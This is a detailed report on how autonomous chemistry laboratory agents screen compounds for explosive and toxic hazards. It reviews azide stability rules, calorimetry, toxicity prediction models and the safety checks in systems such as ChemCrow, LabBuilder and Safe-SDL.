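| Azide ratio of at least 3 | 7/3 = 2.3 | fails |
| Oxygen balance | −210 | not applicable |
| O.R.E.O.S. | no measured onset | incomplete |
| Energy estimate | about 1,500 J/g | above the 500 J/g limit |

Azides with a ratio between 1 and 3 are allowed within limits on amount and concentration, so the azide ratio conflicts less with the Rule of Six than it seems to. At the maximum concentration of one mole per litre, a 0.2-millilitre well would hold about 27 milligrams of benzyl azide, far below the 5-gram limit. The agent would also have to track the concentration, which rises as solvent evaporates. Stanford advises chemists not to concentrate azide mixtures by rotary evaporation or distillation, so a program should check for these steps even when the starting solution is dilute enough.

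Passing both rules wouldn't show that a compound is safe. Nonyl azide passes both, with a ratio of exactly 3, but its energy by the same estimate is about 1,200 joules per gram. The rules also ignore where the azide group is attached. Stanford warns that aromatic azides, with the group directly on a ring, are much less stable than aliphatic ones. Phenyl azide is aromatic but passes the Rule of Six because it has exactly six carbons.

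Stanford gives no error rate for either rule. McMaster University's *SOP Azide Chemistry* (2024) calls both only guidelines and requires chemists to consult the laboratory supervisor before making any organic azide. An agent in such a laboratory would have to refer a planned synthesis of benzyl azide to the supervisor, whatever the calculations showed.

### Checking the estimate with a few milligrams

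Measuring the energy instead of estimating it takes only a small sample. AstraZeneca uses differential scanning calorimetry, the steady-heating test from the Optima Belle investigation. The company seals 1 to 3 milligrams of the compound in a high-pressure crucible and heats it at 5 °C per minute up to 500 °C. Each well of the Toronto plate held about 0.2 milligrams of p-toluidine, so even a 1-milligram sample could require the product of five or more wells.

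The energy measured for a compound can depend on the type of crucible. *Photochemically Mediated Ring Expansion of Indoles and Pyrroles with Chlorodiazirines* reports tests on arylchlorodiazirines and, for one of them, compares a new measurement in a sealed crucible with an older one in a vented pan. The starting temperatures agreed, but the sealed crucible gave an energy about 30 kilojoules per mole higher. A database for an agent should therefore record the type of crucible.

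It should also define the starting temperature. For seven of these compounds, the first sign of heat release appeared at 50 to 62 °C, while the conventional onset temperature, which chemists read from the steeper part of the curve, was 77 to 92 °C. A field called "decomposition temperature" could contain either figure. Andriani (2024), in *Evaluating the thermal stability of chemicals and systems*, adds that equipment that loses too much heat may not detect an onset at all.

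Tickner and colleagues warn that heat release can start up to 100 °C lower on a large scale, and that the method gives no information about gas. They therefore use it on its own only for small-scale work. A result is also valid only for material of similar purity, which is a problem for an agent whose crude product varies from batch to batch.

AstraZeneca considers the official limit of 500 joules per gram too cautious for routine processing and uses 800 instead. The United Nations procedure already exempts organic materials below 800 from its tests of sensitivity to detonation. AstraZeneca makes an exception for azides, for which it recommends limited quantities until it has done further tests. For other compounds above the limit, its tests include heating a small sample in a closed tube and timing the pressure rise, because a fast rise is a better sign of explosive behaviour than the energy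 alone.

The pressure test has false negatives. Among the selected results that Tickner and colleagues published, 14 samples failed the United Nations test for heating under confinement. The pressure test flagged 12 of them, a sensitivity of 86%. One of the two it missed was wet, and the other decomposed in two steps, starting with a slow release of gas. For the detonation tests, the sensitivity was only about 70%. AstraZeneca accepts this lower sensitivity for its own plants, which have no source of detonative shock, but may still need the official test before it transports a material.

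An official explosives classification requires at least 1.5 kilograms of material, according to Han Xia of the drug company Eli Lilly in *Abstracts of the 2024 50th Annual NATAS Conference*. A robot that makes 10 milligrams per batch would need 150,000 batches to produce that much. Xia's project aimed for a screen that needs about one gram and uses a neural network to combine calorimetry results with features of the compound's structure. *Explosivity an unusual challenge in drug development* (Westwood, 2016) describes even tests that use tens to hundreds of grams as a considerable undertaking for a drug in early trials. Most compounds that an agent makes will therefore never have an official explosives classification, and the best evidence they are likely to get is calorimetry on a few milligrams.

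### Estimating toxicity from structure

Toxicity is harder to estimate because it depends on what the body does with a compound. Toxicologists have four common methods for estimating it, none as simple as counting carbon atoms.

A structural alert is a part of a molecule that chemists associate with a particular kind of harm. The aromatic amine group in p-toluidine, for example, is an alert for DNA damage because the body can turn many aromatic amines into compounds that react with DNA. A program can check a molecule against a list of alerts and report any matches. A molecule with no matches could still be harmful because of a structure that isn't on the list.

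In read-across, an assessor finds a similar compound with test results and assumes that the new one will behave the same way. This can give a specific answer, such as a lethal dose, but it requires a good reason to believe that the similarity matters. Hexane and heptane differ by one carbon atom, and most software treats them as nearly identical. The body turns hexane into a compound that damages nerves, while heptane is much less dangerous to them. Read-across can also fail to predict instability. After the Optima Belle explosion, the CSB had the anhydrous form of the disinfectant tested, and it released 434 joules per gram, against 1,077 for the dihydrate. Reading across from the anhydrous form would have put the dihydrate below the 500-joule limit.

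A statistical model learns from thousands of tested compounds to estimate the probability that a new one is toxic. Someone then chooses a cut-off that turns the probability into a yes or no. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) trained a neural network on 11 kinds of test result, including acute oral toxicity, DNA damage in bacteria, and interference with a heart channel.

"Toxic" in such a model may not mean the same as in the GHS. For acute oral toxicity, ToxLens uses a cut-off of 2.5 on a logarithmic scale of moles per kilogram, which is an LD50 of about 420 mg/kg for a compound as light as benzyl azide and about 1,600 mg/kg for one with a molecular weight of 500. Both values are in GHS Category 4, so the "toxic" label covers moderately harmful compounds as well as those that are fatal in tiny doses, and an agent can't use it to enforce a rule about Category 1 or 2.

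The threshold of toxicological concern is an estimate of a safe dose for compounds without test results. Toxicologists sorted several hundred tested chemicals into three classes by structure and gave each class a daily intake that is unlikely to harm anyone. For a 60-kilogram adult, the usual limits are 1,800, 540 and 90 micrograms a day. The limit falls to 0.15 micrograms a day if the compound's structure suggests it could damage DNA. The method excludes some groups, such as metals and certain very potent carcinogens.

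To apply these thresholds, an agent needs a compound's structure and an estimate of exposure to it. A vial with 10 milligrams of a compound in the strictest of the three classes contains about 110 times the daily limit, so the method couldn't show that the vial is safe. It is more useful for traces, such as residue on a robot's gripper. The limits are for swallowing a compound every day, though, so they are little help in judging the danger of a single breath of concentrated vapour.

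### How often are the models wrong?

A toxicity model can score well just because its test compounds resemble its training compounds. If a model was trained on one chlorinated pesticide and tested on another that differs by a single atom, a correct prediction is little evidence that it will work on a new kind of molecule. Strømme and colleagues reduced this problem by removing near-duplicates, grouping similar molecules into clusters, and keeping each cluster entirely inside or entirely outside the training set.

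Under these conditions, ToxLens had an average AUROC of 0.83, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen toxic compound above a randomly chosen non-toxic one about 83% of the time. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the quality of its yes-or-no answers, was 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ToxLens outperformed four simpler models on all 11 kinds of result.

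Different mixes of errors can produce a coefficient of 0.44. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 compounds are toxic, and a model flags 50 of them, misses the other 50 and raises 50 false alarms. Its coefficient is 0.44 and its accuracy is 90%, but its sensitivity is only 50%. A program that labelled every compound safe would have the same accuracy. For an agent, the number of missed toxic compounds matters more than the accuracy, so a laboratory should ask for the sensitivity at the cut-off it plans to use. Lowering the cut-off would catch more toxic compounds but also raise more false alarms.

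### The applicability domain

A model's applicability domain is the range of chemical structures for which it has been validated. The model still produces a number for compounds outside that range, and that number looks the same as any other, so software has to check separately whether a compound is within the range.

*Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a free programming library for chemistry that offers 11 ways to make this check. One of the simplest is a bounding box. If the training compounds had molecular weights between 100 and 500 and between zero and six rings, the box would include every compound within both ranges. That includes a compound with a weight of 120 and six rings, even if no training compound came close to that combination. Another method avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the nearest training compounds, but someone has to choose the maximum distance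 allowed.

Chemists often measure similarity with the Tanimoto coefficient, which divides the number of structural features that two molecules share by the number found in either. If two molecules have 50 different features between them and share 20, the coefficient is 0.4. Strømme and colleagues found that ToxLens ranked compounds better and gave more realistic probabilities when the compounds were more similar to its training data.

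Novel compounds tend to lie outside a toxicity model's domain because the training data come from compounds already made and tested. An agent searching for new compounds is looking for structures that these data lack. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (Pearce and Ibrahim, 2025) used a generative model to design new scent molecules, which are usually small and fairly simple. Of the 6,765 candidates that contained rings, 2,499 (37%) had a core framework absent from all the training sets. A compound with a new framework isn't necessarily outside a toxicity model's domain, but the model has to extrapolate from other frameworks.

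A model can be wrong even about a compound inside its applicability domain. Heptane would be well inside the domain of a model trained on hexane and its relatives, but the model could still wrongly predict that heptane damages nerves. The domain check is most useful for ruling predictions out. If a compound is outside the domain, an agent should treat it as unclassified for that hazard, whatever the model predicts.

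### Conformal prediction

Most models label a compound either "toxic" or "non-toxic" even when there is little evidence. Conformal prediction lets a model return both labels. It uses a calibration set, a group of compounds with known results that were not used to train the model.

ToxLens applies the method to each kind of toxicity as follows:

1. For each calibration compound, software calculates how much probability the model gave to the wrong answer. If a toxic compound got a 70% probability of being toxic, its error score is 0.3.
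2. The software ranks the scores and picks a limit that about 95% of them don't exceed. With 99 compounds, this is the 95th-smallest score.
3. For a new compound, it calculates what the error score would be if the compound were toxic, and again if it were non-toxic. Each answer whose score is within the limit goes into the set.

Suppose the limit is 0.7. If a compound has a 10% probability of being toxic, the answer "toxic" has a score of 0.9 and "non-toxic" has a score of 0.1, so the set contains only "non-toxic". If the probability is 60%, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, and the set contains both answers. An agent can treat a set with both answers much like an inconclusive test.

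The method guarantees that, on average, at least 95% of the sets will contain the right answer, however poor the model is. A poor model just returns both answers more often. But the guarantee requires the calibration compounds and the new compound to be exchangeable, meaning they are like random draws from the same pool, in any order. A compound that an agent designed to be unlike known ones is not a random draw from that pool, so the guarantee is weakest for novel compounds, where it is most needed.

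The 95% is also an average over all compounds, toxic and non-toxic. If 5% of compounds are toxic, software that always returned "non-toxic" would be right 95% of the time while missing every toxic compound. A laboratory can avoid this by calibrating separately on toxic compounds, if it has enough of them, so that the guarantee applies to them as a group.

Strømme and colleagues calibrated on compounds that they had also used to select the best version of the model, so they treat 95% as a target and don't claim the guarantee. If neither answer is within the limit, ToxLens returns the more probable one. For example, with a limit of 0.3 and a 45% probability of toxicity, both answers fail and the output is "non-toxic", although the probability of that answer is only 55%. An agent's safety rule should treat such a case as uncertain.

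### GHS levels for AI-generated molecules

*MolSafeEval* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing AI models that design molecules. The system makes predictions similar to hazard statements, which ToxLens doesn't predict. Its database contains 83,925 compounds, including 42,275 that ECHA lists as hazardous. In a procedure that resembles automated read-across, software uses the Tanimoto coefficient to find the compounds most similar to a new molecule, and a language model uses their records to predict the molecule's hazards and explain its reasoning.

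Xu and colleagues sorted 68 GHS hazard statements into five levels. Level 5 includes fatal poisons, explosives and extremely flammable substances. Level 4 includes self-reactive and toxic ones, while level 1 covers hazards such as drowsiness and corrosion of metals. They then combine a molecule's levels into one score:

total = Σ h / (1 + h_max − h)

Here h is the level of each predicted hazard and h_max is the highest of these levels. A molecule with hazards at levels 5, 4 and 2 scores 5/1 + 4/2 + 2/4 = 7.5.

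This total is a poor basis for a safety rule. The published scores reach 26.9, which is possible only if several hazards at the same level each count in full. A molecule with two level-4 hazards therefore scores 8, while one whose only hazard is that it explodes scores 5. The total may help compare large batches of molecules, but an agent should use the individual hazard statements.

To test the system, Xu and colleagues split the known molecules into five groups by core structure and predicted the hazards of each group from the other four. The table shows the results for the language model DeepSeek-V3. The score for DNA damage is the share of correct answers, and the other scores measure the overlap between the predicted and recorded hazard levels.

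| Prediction | Language model alone | With retrieved records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA damage | 0.693 | 0.829 |
| Physical hazards | 0.441 | 0.707 |
| Health hazards | 0.293 | 0.771 |
| Environmental hazards | 0.199 | 0.725 |

Retrieval improves predictions a lot, so an agent shouldn't rely on a language model's unaided prediction for a new molecule if it can look up similar ones. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, however, and current ones may do better without retrieval. 3MTox, a specialised toxicity predictor, did almost as well as the full system, scoring 0.828 for DNA damage.

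These scores don't measure the false-negative rate. The GHS records in the database also come from compounds that ECHA lists as hazardous, and there is no matching set of compounds that were assessed and found not to meet the hazard criteria. The validation therefore shows that the system can often tell one hazard level from another, but not how well it separates hazardous molecules from harmless ones.

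Xu and colleagues then applied the system to molecules from 28 generative models. It predicted harm to the lungs or airways for more than 90% of the molecules from some models, including 93.6% for one called MiDi. The share predicted to cause cancer ranged from 8% to 60%. Physical hazards were the smallest problem, and most models scored below the average for the known hazardous compounds. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers had filtered out highly reactive and explosive groups when they selected drug-like molecules for training.

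The toxicity rates are predictions, and a system that retrieves mostly hazardous neighbours may overestimate them. The comparison between models is more informative because the same system assessed them all. The choice of generative model may therefore greatly change how many hazardous candidates an agent must handle. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their system may miss new mechanisms of toxicity because it learns from known hazards.

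### Compounds that nobody planned to make

All these methods start from a structure, usually that of the target compound. But a reaction vessel also contains leftover reagents, short-lived intermediates and by-products, any of which may be more dangerous than the target.

*Scalable Synthesis of a Masked Thiophenol as an Air-Stable, Odorless Intermediate* describes how chemists working on a route to the cancer drug candidate tozasertib used calorimetry to check a salt that contained nitro groups. They put the results into formulas that estimate sensitivity to impact and the ability to spread an explosion. The older version, by Yoshida, raised no concern about the salt, while a more cautious version from the drug company Pfizer flagged it as possibly sensitive to shock. The chemists then tested 3,5-dinitrobenzoic acid, which could plausibly form if the salt decomposed, and both versions identified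 it as a potential explosive. An agent that screened only the salt, and only with Yoshida's version, would have missed both warnings.

Azide chemistry has similar problems. Stanford warns that sodium azide can form explosive by-products with halogenated solvents such as dichloromethane, and a toxic, explosive gas or liquid with strong acids. None of the screens for benzyl azide would detect a bad choice of solvent or waste container, because these by-products aren't part of benzyl azide's structure. According to CSB, the disinfectant at Optima Belle can also decompose to form nitrogen trichloride, a toxic and explosive liquid that was missing from Clearon's data sheet.

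The University of Georgia's *Explosives SOP* requires chemists who make new compounds to consider whether explosive by-products could form. It also requires formal approval for changes to the concentrations, volumes or conditions of an approved procedure. The approval requirement is hard to reconcile with an agent whose job is to vary those conditions, since each change can alter the by-products.

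Software could predict likely by-products and screen them as well. If it listed five for each of the 10,080 reactions in OpenAI's project, it would have 50,400 structures to check. The computing would be quick, but a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 2,500 false alarms. The list would also miss unexpected by-products, and a model can't screen a compound whose structure is unknown.

A program can partly get around this by screening everything in the vessel. By-products can contain only atoms from the starting mixture, the air or the equipment. If a reagent has an azide group, the program can apply the limits for azides to the entire mixture, even if the target has none. The amount of starting material also limits how much of a by-product can form. A well with 0.2 milligrams of p-toluidine can't produce more than a trace of anything made from it, while the same reaction with 20 grams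 could produce enough of an explosive by-product to kill someone.

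## How do present laboratory agents use hazard data, and how well?

A laboratory agent can base its hazard decisions on a database lookup, a language model's judgement, or an engineering limit that software compares with the state of the equipment. Many systems combine these, for example by having a language model read the database results. The differences matter most when a compound has no hazard record. A lookup returns nothing, a language model usually gives an answer anyway, and the figure needed for an engineering limit may be missing.

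### Looking hazards up: ChemCrow and its successors

*ChemCrow* (2023) describes one of the first chemistry agents with built-in safety lookups. The agent connects the language model GPT-4 to 18 tools, some of them for safety. GPT-4 works in a loop in which it writes down a thought, names a tool and supplies an input. The program then runs the tool and returns the result as an "observation" for the next thought. The journal version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), reports that the agent planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts and ran them on a robotic platform at IBM.

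The agent compares a molecule with lists of controlled chemicals, such as weapons precursors, and stops if it finds a match. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, reports that the agent also uses the GHS classification to check for explosives and draws on safety data from PubChem. When a user asked for a synthesis of paracetamol, the agent found that the drug was not a controlled chemical and went ahead, adding general laboratory safety advice.

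According to Bran and colleagues, execution stops if the agent deems the reaction dangerous and otherwise proceeds. They describe no separate outcome for a molecule without a record. Whatever a tool returns for such a molecule, whether a blank or an error message, goes back to GPT-4 as an observation. Unless a hard-coded rule covers the case, GPT-4 then uses its own judgement to decide what to do. The four syntheses did not test this case, because all four products were known compounds.

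A lookup can also succeed and still miss the hazard. The GHS classes AIBN as a self-reactive substance, so a check for the explosives class alone would miss it. Many common laboratory solvents slowly form explosive peroxides in storage, but the GHS has no hazard statement for this, according to AIChE's *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets*. European law adds its own code, EUH019. Distilling an old bottle of such a solvent concentrates the peroxides, and an agent that checked only GHS hazard statements would get no warning of this.

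Later agents kept the lookup but changed the steps around it. In *SciToolAgent* (2025), the agent converts a molecule's structure, written as a line of text, to a CAS registry number and uses the number to retrieve safety information from PubChem. This works for a registered compound such as aspirin, but a compound that a robot has just made for the first time has no registry number, so the lookup fails before it reaches the database. The number also omits physical form, which determines whether aluminium powder catches fire in air.

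SciToolAgent also has a separate safety module. In one example, it identified the product of a planned synthesis, 4-chlorophenol, as toxic and issued a warning. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods for running a language model as an agent, made no safety check. The example shows that the module runs its check, but not how often it misses hazards or raises false alarms. A warning about careful handling is also of little use in a laboratory with nobody there to read it.

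ChemMCP's *SafetyCheck* (2025), a tool that other agents can call, looks a molecule up online and has a language model summarize its GHS classification, health and laboratory safety, and societal concerns. For ethanol, the summary begins by describing it as highly flammable and irritating to eyes and skin. This suits a chemist, but a program with a rule about Category 2 flammable liquids would have to turn the prose back into a category. Errors could enter when the data is converted to prose and again when it is converted back, so the program would do better to take the category directly from the database.

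### A synthesis planner with 1,225 inferred toxicity scores

Some developers have models supply the hazard values themselves. *From Feasible to Practical* (Hastedt, Zhang and del Rio Chanona, 2026) describes MORetro*, a program that plans syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a laboratory can buy. It looks for routes that do well on sustainability, toxicity and ease of scaling up. It returns every route it finds that no other route beats on all three counts, and leaves the choice to the chemist.

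To compare toxicity, the program needs a score for each of the 1,375 catalysts and solvents that a reaction might use. Hastedt and colleagues found scores for about 150 of them in a published guide to solvents and a study of catalyst metals. They had the language model GPT-4o score the rest, about 1,225 or 89%.

The prompt casts GPT-4o as an expert toxicologist and asks for a number from 0 (non-toxic) to 1 (extremely toxic). It lists the evidence to use in order of priority:

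1. reference studies of the same or similar compounds;
2. acute toxicity data, such as an LD50;
3. environmental impact and persistence;
4. regulatory classifications, including the GHS;
5. structural alerts and known mechanisms of toxicity.

This is a sensible order. GPT-4o also has to justify each score in two or three sentences, but the planner uses only the number. The planner therefore cannot distinguish a 0.5 based on a measured lethal dose from a 0.5 based on a structural alert, and the scale has no value for "unknown".

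Hastedt and colleagues report no check of GPT-4o's scores. A simple check would be to have GPT-4o estimate the 150 published scores without seeing them, then compare the results. The planner's own tests can't reveal mistakes in the scores, because those tests measure how well the planner finds routes with low total scores. If GPT-4o gave a poisonous catalyst a score of 0.1, a route that used it would count as a success.

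The planner also adds up the toxicity scores of the steps in a route. Four steps at 0.3 each total 1.2, so on toxicity alone the planner would rank a single step at 1.0, the score for the most hazardous agents, ahead of them. Adding scores this way would be a poor safety rule, though it may be reasonable for comparing the overall burden of two routes. Hastedt and colleagues use the scores only for ranking and leave the chemical accuracy of their objectives to future work. Reusing the list of 1,375 scores as a robot's toxicity database would be dangerous, because the numbers alone would not distinguish the 150 from the rest.

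Hastedt and colleagues support their use of GPT-4o by citing *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025), which compared language models with chemists on a set of questions called ChemBench. The full set has 2,788 questions, and 19 chemists answered a subset of it. The best model, o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. However, toxicity and safety was one of the models' weak topics, and the models were overconfident. The study is therefore good evidence that models know a lot of chemistry, but rather poor support for Hastedt and colleagues' use of GPT-4o.

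On a sample of ChemBench questions from a German certification exam on prohibited chemicals, GPT-4 got 71% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the chemists 3%. The models did much worse on safety questions overall. Mirza and colleagues conclude that success on exam questions does not carry over to questions further from the training material. They also note that some models' safety filters blocked answers to certain questions, which slightly lowered the scores on some topics.

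### LabBuilder's yes-or-no hazards

*LabBuilder* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs virtual laboratories where developers can test robots. The system turns a request for an experiment into a protocol, then arranges benches, instruments and reagents in a simulated room. It needs data on which liquids are flammable to keep them away from hot plates.

Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model, labels each of the 176 items in the system's catalogue yes or no for nine properties: flammable, explosive, volatile or toxic, glass container, heat source, acid, base, oxidizer and active metal. Software turns these labels into placement rules, such as a required distance between a flammable reagent and a heat source. If the required distance is two metres and the actual distance is one, that pair scores 0.5 out of 1. If Gemini has wrongly labelled the reagent as non-flammable, the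 software never creates the pair, and the reagent can be placed beside a hot plate without lowering the score.

A yes-or-no answer can't show that nobody has tested a chemical, or that its hazard depends on concentration, as hydrogen peroxide's does. The combined property "volatile or toxic" is also true of both a fairly harmless solvent that evaporates quickly and a poisonous salt that doesn't evaporate.

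Cao and colleagues run automatic checks that every item in a protocol is in the catalogue, that each step has the required fields, and that the locations exist and suit the operation. They report no check of whether Gemini's answers are true. As with the Cambridge functions that compare an agent's records with an ontology, a record can pass because it has the right form, even if its content is false. One of the paper's example records gives a test tube a height of 0.00235 metres, or about 2.4 millimetres, although this is an error about size and not hazard.

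The team also tested the system without the descriptive and hazard labels. Over 30 experiments, the score for keeping flammable reagents away from heat fell from 0.725 to 0.452. An experiment scores zero if any required item is missing, and only 83.3% of the full system's layouts were complete, so its highest possible score was 0.833. The average among complete layouts was therefore 0.725 / 0.833, or about 0.87. Without the labels, 78.6% of layouts were complete, and the same calculation gives about 0.58. The labels clearly affect where the system places items, but the measurement can't show that the labels are correct, because the scoring also relies on the items' recorded properties.

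A few wrong labels may not matter for generating simulated practice rooms, where no one can be hurt. Before using the labels in the rules for a real robot, a laboratory would need to compare them with hazard records, which would be a modest job for a catalogue of 176 items.

Having a second language model review the values is cheaper but less reliable. In the ChemCrow study, four chemists and a language model called EvaluatorGPT each compared the agent's answers to 14 tasks with those of GPT-4 alone. The chemists preferred ChemCrow for its accuracy, while EvaluatorGPT preferred GPT-4, whose answers were more fluent but often wrong. Bran and colleagues concluded that a model can't reliably grade answers to questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. Both models are old now, and a current reviewer would catch more errors, but two models trained on similar texts may still make the same mistake.

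### Safe-SDL and limits on the laboratory's state

*Safe-SDL* takes the final decision away from the language model. The model still plans, but separate software compares every command with a set of limits before the equipment moves. The allowed region is

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}

Here x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, equipment positions, the materials and their locations, and the progress of the procedure. Each function cᵢ encodes one limit, and the state is allowed only if every cᵢ(x) is zero or negative.

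For example, a temperature limit of 120 °C could be written as c₁(x) = T − 120. The function gives −10 at 110 °C, so the state is allowed, and 10 at 130 °C, so the software blocks the command.

*Safe-SDL* lists chemical compatibility among the limits. The simplest version, which is an illustration and not a formula from the paper, would be c₂(x) = k × m₁ × m₂. The masses of the two chemicals in the vessel are m₁ and m₂, and k comes from a reactivity database: 1 if the pair is incompatible and 0 if it is compatible. For 50 grams of one chemical and 10 grams of the other, the results are:

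| Database entry for the pair | k | c₂(x) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incompatible | 1 | 500 | block |
| Compatible | 0 | 0 | allow |
| No entry | missing | no value | undefined |

Without an entry, the software can't determine whether c₂(x) is at most zero. The state has to satisfy every limit, so one undefined function leaves the answer unknown even if all the others give clear results. A programmer then has to choose a value for k, and the definition of C contains no rule for choosing it. Setting k to 0 treats an unknown pair as compatible, while setting it to 1 blocks every pair that nobody has studied.

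If a value is wrong, the software still enforces it exactly. A limit based on the decomposition temperature in Clearon's data sheet would have allowed the heating at Optima Belle, just as a simple lookup rule would.

### Slowing down near a limit

*Safe-SDL* proposes a control barrier function, a technique from control engineering, for limits that the equipment can approach gradually. The function defines a safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and restricts how fast that margin may shrink. The controller then carries out the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested.

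With a limit of 120 °C, the margin is h = 120 − T. Suppose the controller lets the margin shrink by at most 10% of its current value per minute. It can then heat by up to 5 °C per minute at 70 °C, by up to 1 °C per minute at 110 °C, and not at all at 120 °C. If the agent requests 3 °C per minute, the controller allows this at 70 °C but reduces it to 1 °C per minute at 110 °C.

This calculation assumes that only the heater warms the vessel. If the reaction adds 2 °C per minute, the controller at 110 °C has to cool the vessel by 1 °C per minute to stay within the same restriction. It therefore needs data on how much heat the reaction gives off, and enough cooling. A controller that can only switch off the heater cannot meet the restriction in this case, and could not have saved the dryer at Optima Belle.

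This method doesn't suit chemical compatibility well. The controller can measure how close a temperature is to its limit, but a robot either has or hasn't poured bleach into acid, so the software has to catch that mistake before execution. *Safe-SDL* provides for this with a simulation. After the agent submits a request, the software reserves the equipment, reads the sensors, simulates the step and tests the simulated result against the limits. It then carries out the step and confirms the outcome.

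*Safe-SDL* gives an example in which an agent plans to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the agent revises the plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. No GHS category covers this kind of hazard, so the simulation adds protection. But it requires data on how fast the reaction runs and how much heat it releases. For novel reactions, *Safe-SDL* suggests conservative assumptions and narrower conditions until someone has measured both.

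The checks also depend on an accurate record of the vessel's contents. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the target. The instrument identified molecules by mass and could not distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps with the wrong material. The harm was scientific, but from then on the software would have evaluated every limit for a substance that was only partly present. *Safe-SDL* also lists chemical synthesis incidents in which misidentified materials led to incompatible mixtures.

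The framework is mostly a proposal. Its evaluation draws on benchmarks and systems from other groups and on accounts of incidents. It presents the catalyst example as a documented intervention but does not name the reaction. It also defines useful measures, such as incidents per hour of operation and the share of safe steps that the software wrongly stops. The framework is supported largely by benchmark results in which language models overlook hazards. Those results are a good reason to put some check between the model and the equipment, but they provide no evidence of how many accidents these particular checks would prevent.

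### LabSafety Bench

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind that argument, tested 19 models on laboratory safety in biology, chemistry and physics. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with an image, and 404 descriptions of laboratory scenes. For each scene, a model had to list the hazards and predict what would happen if someone took a particular unsafe action. GPT-4o drafted much of the material, and human experts checked and corrected it.

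| Test | Questions | Best model | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, text only | 632 | GPT-4o | 86.6% |
| Multiple choice with an image | 133 | GPT-4o | 85.0% |
| Identifying hazards in a scene | 1,616 | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% |
| Predicting consequences | 1,512 | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% |

Identifying hazards was the hardest task and the closest to an agent's work, because an agent must recognize hazards without four answer options to choose from. Models covered 70% of the most common hazards on average, but only 53% of the points about improper operation. They did worse on chemistry than on biology and physics.

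In one scene, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. The expected answer includes three hazards: the vapour can catch fire, hot containers or spills can cause burns, and breathing the vapour can cause harm. GPT-4o described the fire risk in several ways but missed the other two. A hazard record for toluene would have given an agent the warning about breathing the vapour.

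The scores measure only the share of expected points that an answer covers, so a model can gain by listing more hazards and loses nothing for false alarms. This probably explains why GPT-4o-mini beat the larger GPT-4o. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, GPT-4o came out ahead. A long list of possible hazards is of little use to an agent without a way to decide which of them should stop the work. Another language model, o3-mini, graded the answers, though the team checked more than 200 of its grades by hand and found no mistakes.

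The tested models are also out of date. The newest, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, came out in January 2025, and OpenAI's project with Molecule.one already used GPT-5.4. The claim that no model passes 70% on hazard identification therefore applies to the 19 models tested and shouldn't be extended to the agents of late 2026. Current models are much stronger in general and would very likely score higher on this test.

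Newer benchmarks focus more on what a robot sees and does. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests whether a model can recognize hazards and plan safely from the operator's position, at several levels of risk. It focuses on laboratories because hazards there can be hard to see, as with transparent glassware, and because mistakes usually can't be undone. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) addresses spotting hazards in images of a laboratory. Models that do this could catch a missing label or an open bottle beside a flame, which hazard databases don't record.

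### Do agents do better with hazard data?

For LabSafety Bench, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with and without ChemCrow's tools. With the tools, the models did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions and slightly better on questions about lab scenarios, mainly at predicting consequences. They suspect that the right information was hard to retrieve for short questions touching several topics, while a full scenario gave the search more context.

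Zhou and colleagues then tested retrieval by itself. For each question, software found the two most relevant passages in a collection of safety guidance from bodies such as OSHA and the World Health Organization and placed them before the question. Most models did worse with these passages, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They suggest that correct but general advice distracted the models from the details of the question.

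Neither experiment tested whether hazard data help. ChemCrow combines its safety lookups with many other tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the lookups. The second experiment used general guidance, such as advice on fume hoods, rather than records of particular chemicals, which give values such as the flash point of toluene.

Other results suggest that the type of information matters a great deal, since structured records about the right chemicals seem to help and loosely related prose can hurt. The models tested in ChemBench lacked many specific facts, and letting them search scientific papers did not fix this. Mirza and colleagues think the missing facts are mostly in specialized databases, such as PubChem and the German hazardous-substance database GESTIS, which the chemists in their study used. Xu and colleagues' model also made much better predictions for new molecules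 once it had the hazard records of similar compounds.

Researchers could test directly whether hazard databases help an agent by giving it the same experimental plans twice, once with access to the databases and once without. Chemists would decide beforehand which steps are dangerous, and the researchers would count the dangerous steps that the agent allowed and the harmless ones that it stopped. Some plans should include compounds with no record in the databases, because an agent that has learned to rely on the databases might do worse on these than an agent without access.

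### Could a strong model replace the databases?

There is a serious case for relying on the model. Databases are incomplete and often disagree. A model can take into account the amount, the solvent and the vessel, which a hazard category leaves out. It can also read a whole safety data sheet, so it would probably have found the warnings about the Optima Belle powder that a lookup of one field would miss. A current model may already assess common chemicals better than software that applies PubChem's entries mechanically.

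A safety rule's decisions need to be traceable as well as accurate. After an accident or a near miss, an investigator has to find out why the agent allowed the step. If the verdict came from a record, the investigator can look up the record, its date and the test behind it. A model can explain its verdict, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. ChemCrow's developers told GPT-4 to prefer its tools to its own knowledge, so an investigator can at least see what the tools returned.

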